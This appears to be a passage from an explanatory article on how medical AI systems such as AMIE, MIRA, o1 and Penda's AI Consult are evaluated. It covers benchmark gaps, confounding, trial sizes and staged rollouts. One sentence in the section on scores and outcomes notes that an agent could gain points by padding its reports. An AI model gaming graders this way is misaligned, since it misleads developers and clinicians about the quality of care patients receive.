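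In a separate test on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, a modified MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed a hospital bed and nine of the 42 who could have gone home. This pattern is cautious, but the unnecessary admissions would strain a full hospital.

Ferber and colleagues also describe MIRA's accuracy as stable when the patient's traits changed, but their evidence is weak. Changing the patient's sex lowered accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). The drop was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing six changes, but 80 cases per change are too few to rule out a large effect.

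### AMIE and a test on real emergency records

Google's AMIE is a system that takes patients' medical histories by text chat. The table in the *Nature Medicine* comment lists three studies of AMIE, all of which used actors as patients.

| Study | What the graders assessed | Primary care physicians | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 2025 | Right diagnosis among the top three | 76% | 90% |
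| Saab and colleagues, 2026 | Right diagnosis among the top three, with images and documents | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues, 2026 | Appropriate management plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

The physicians were not used to text chat, which took away the physical examination and most of what they learn from a patient's face and voice, so some of AMIE's lead comes from a format that suits a language model. The third study followed each scenario over several visits, which is closer to how doctors manage long-term illness, but its cases lacked the chart review that real care involves. The researchers say AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care, according to Nature Asia.

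In a 2026 *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 had a smaller lead over physicians on real records than on written cases. The model scored 89% on written management cases, and physicians scored 34%. When both gave second opinions on 76 real emergency patients, o1 was exactly or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 55.3%, a difference of nine patients. The two tasks differed, so realism may not fully explain the smaller lead, but a 55-point lead on written cases doesn't guarantee a similar lead on real ones.

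### Penda: advice that clinicians used

The Penda Health study in Kenya went further, because clinicians used the AI's advice while treating patients. Penda, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult with OpenAI. It checks the clinician's notes and decisions during the visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong. The clinician decides how to respond.

OpenAI and Penda reported in 2025 on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions, so a diagnostic error rate of 25% would fall to about 21%. Penda had to coach its clinicians and encourage them to act on the alerts, as well as install the software, to achieve these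 reductions.

This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, since it includes what clinicians did with the advice. But the reviewers worked from the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was. The share of patients who later said they weren't feeling better also did not differ significantly between the two groups.

### Benchmark questions and real needs

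A score can also fail to predict the quality of care because the test questions differ from the problems patients have. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks, including HealthBench, by topic, purpose and type of patient. Two physicians checked 80 questions and considered 97% of the labels reasonable.

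| | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US office visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of the questions, and text copied directly from a medical record in 0.6%. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts together made up less than 0.7%, and most of those questions came from forum posts rather than the kind of conversation someone in crisis would have with a chatbot. Patients over 65 were mentioned in 4.6%.

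Office visits are an imperfect comparison because people may take different problems to a chatbot than to a doctor. The 4.6% figure is also probably too low, since many older people don't state their age. The study left out 1,327 questions from health professionals, so it doesn't cover benchmarks for clinicians' tools. Rajkomar and colleagues argue only that the benchmarks they studied give little evidence about whether models do worse on the missing topics.

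The mix of questions can greatly affect a model's score. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions about chronic conditions correctly and 92% of all others. On a benchmark where 5.5% of the questions are about chronic conditions, it would score about 90%. In a clinic where 39% are, it would be right about 80% of the time. Evaluators can reweight the scores to match their own patients, but only if the benchmark has enough questions on the neglected topics.

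Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building tests from what people really type into these systems. In an interview with Science News, Raji also asked hospitals to publish lists of the AI products they use and to share how staff work with them.

### Do better scores go with better outcomes?

The most direct way to find out would be to grade an agent's reports, follow the patients and see whether those with better reports did better. This is harder than it sounds, because sicker patients are also harder to write about. Suppose the grade has no effect at all on what happens to 200 patients:

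| | Patients with high-graded reports | Serious complications | Patients with low-graded reports | Serious complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Complex cases | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All cases | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |

When simple and complex cases are combined, low-graded reports appear to be two and a half times as dangerous as high-graded ones, but the grade makes no difference within either group. A study of whether grades predict better care therefore has to compare patients who were equally ill to begin with.

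Even a sound correlation between scores and outcomes across patients wouldn't show that a developer can improve care by raising the score, because an agent could gain points just by padding its reports. Researchers would need several trials of different agents to check whether larger gains in score came with larger gains for patients. Medical researchers ask for the same evidence about any surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as stroke.

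The comparisons of MAI-DxO, MIRA and AMIE can't show whether graded quality predicts better care, because nobody treated a patient on the systems' advice. According to the supplement to the *Nature Medicine* comment, none of the eight studies in its table establishes safety or effectiveness in real care. One benchmark score may not even predict another. The same supplement notes that models' safety scores on NOHARM correlated only moderately with their results on existing tests of AI ability and medical knowledge.

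Of these studies, Penda's comes closest to testing whether graded quality predicts better care, because it measured both graded errors and how patients felt. Errors fell with AI Consult, but the study detected no change in recovery. The prevented errors may have mattered little to most patients, many of whom would have recovered anyway, or the benefit may have been too small for the study to detect.

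### Trials and fast-changing models

Small benefits need very large trials. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is roughly:

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of the event without and with the agent. In the 1,000-patient example, the agent cut wrong diagnoses from 20% to 12%, and a trial needs about 330 patients per group to detect that. If the agent also cut serious complications from 10% to 9.5%, a trial would need about 55,000 patients per group to detect it. Penda's 39,849 visits would be more than enough to detect the first reduction but too few to detect the second. Real trials need more patients than these figures, because outcomes for patients who see the same clinician are not independent.

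By the time such a trial ends, developers will have replaced the model. Even simulation studies lag behind, as MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview, models from 2024, and its results appeared in June 2026. The MAI-DxO paper took 16 months to go from preprint to journal. If a newer model is safer, requiring a separate trial before each version is used would leave patients with a worse model or no help at all.

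This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a model with higher scores will lead to better patient care, which the trials are supposed to establish. In Goh and colleagues' first study, an AI that scored 18 points above the doctors improved their scores by only two points. A better model could even make care worse if doctors stop checking its answers and miss the remaining errors.

Hospitals can reduce the conflict by randomising the order in which clinics get the agent. Few hospitals can introduce it everywhere on the same day, so they can compare the clinics that have it with those still waiting. The trial then tests the whole service, including the alerts, the training and the rules for updates, instead of one version of the model. Before clinicians see an update, it would have to pass a fixed set of cases and a period of running with its output hidden from them. The hospital should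 record which version each patient's clinician used, because good average results could otherwise hide a harmful update.

Researchers can report error rates from such a trial within months and continue to collect patient outcomes for years. That order is reasonable if a clinician reviews the agent's advice. Letting an agent prescribe without review removes the person most likely to catch a doubled dose, so it makes sense to require evidence on patient outcomes before hospitals widely adopt such an agent, even if the model is a year old by then.
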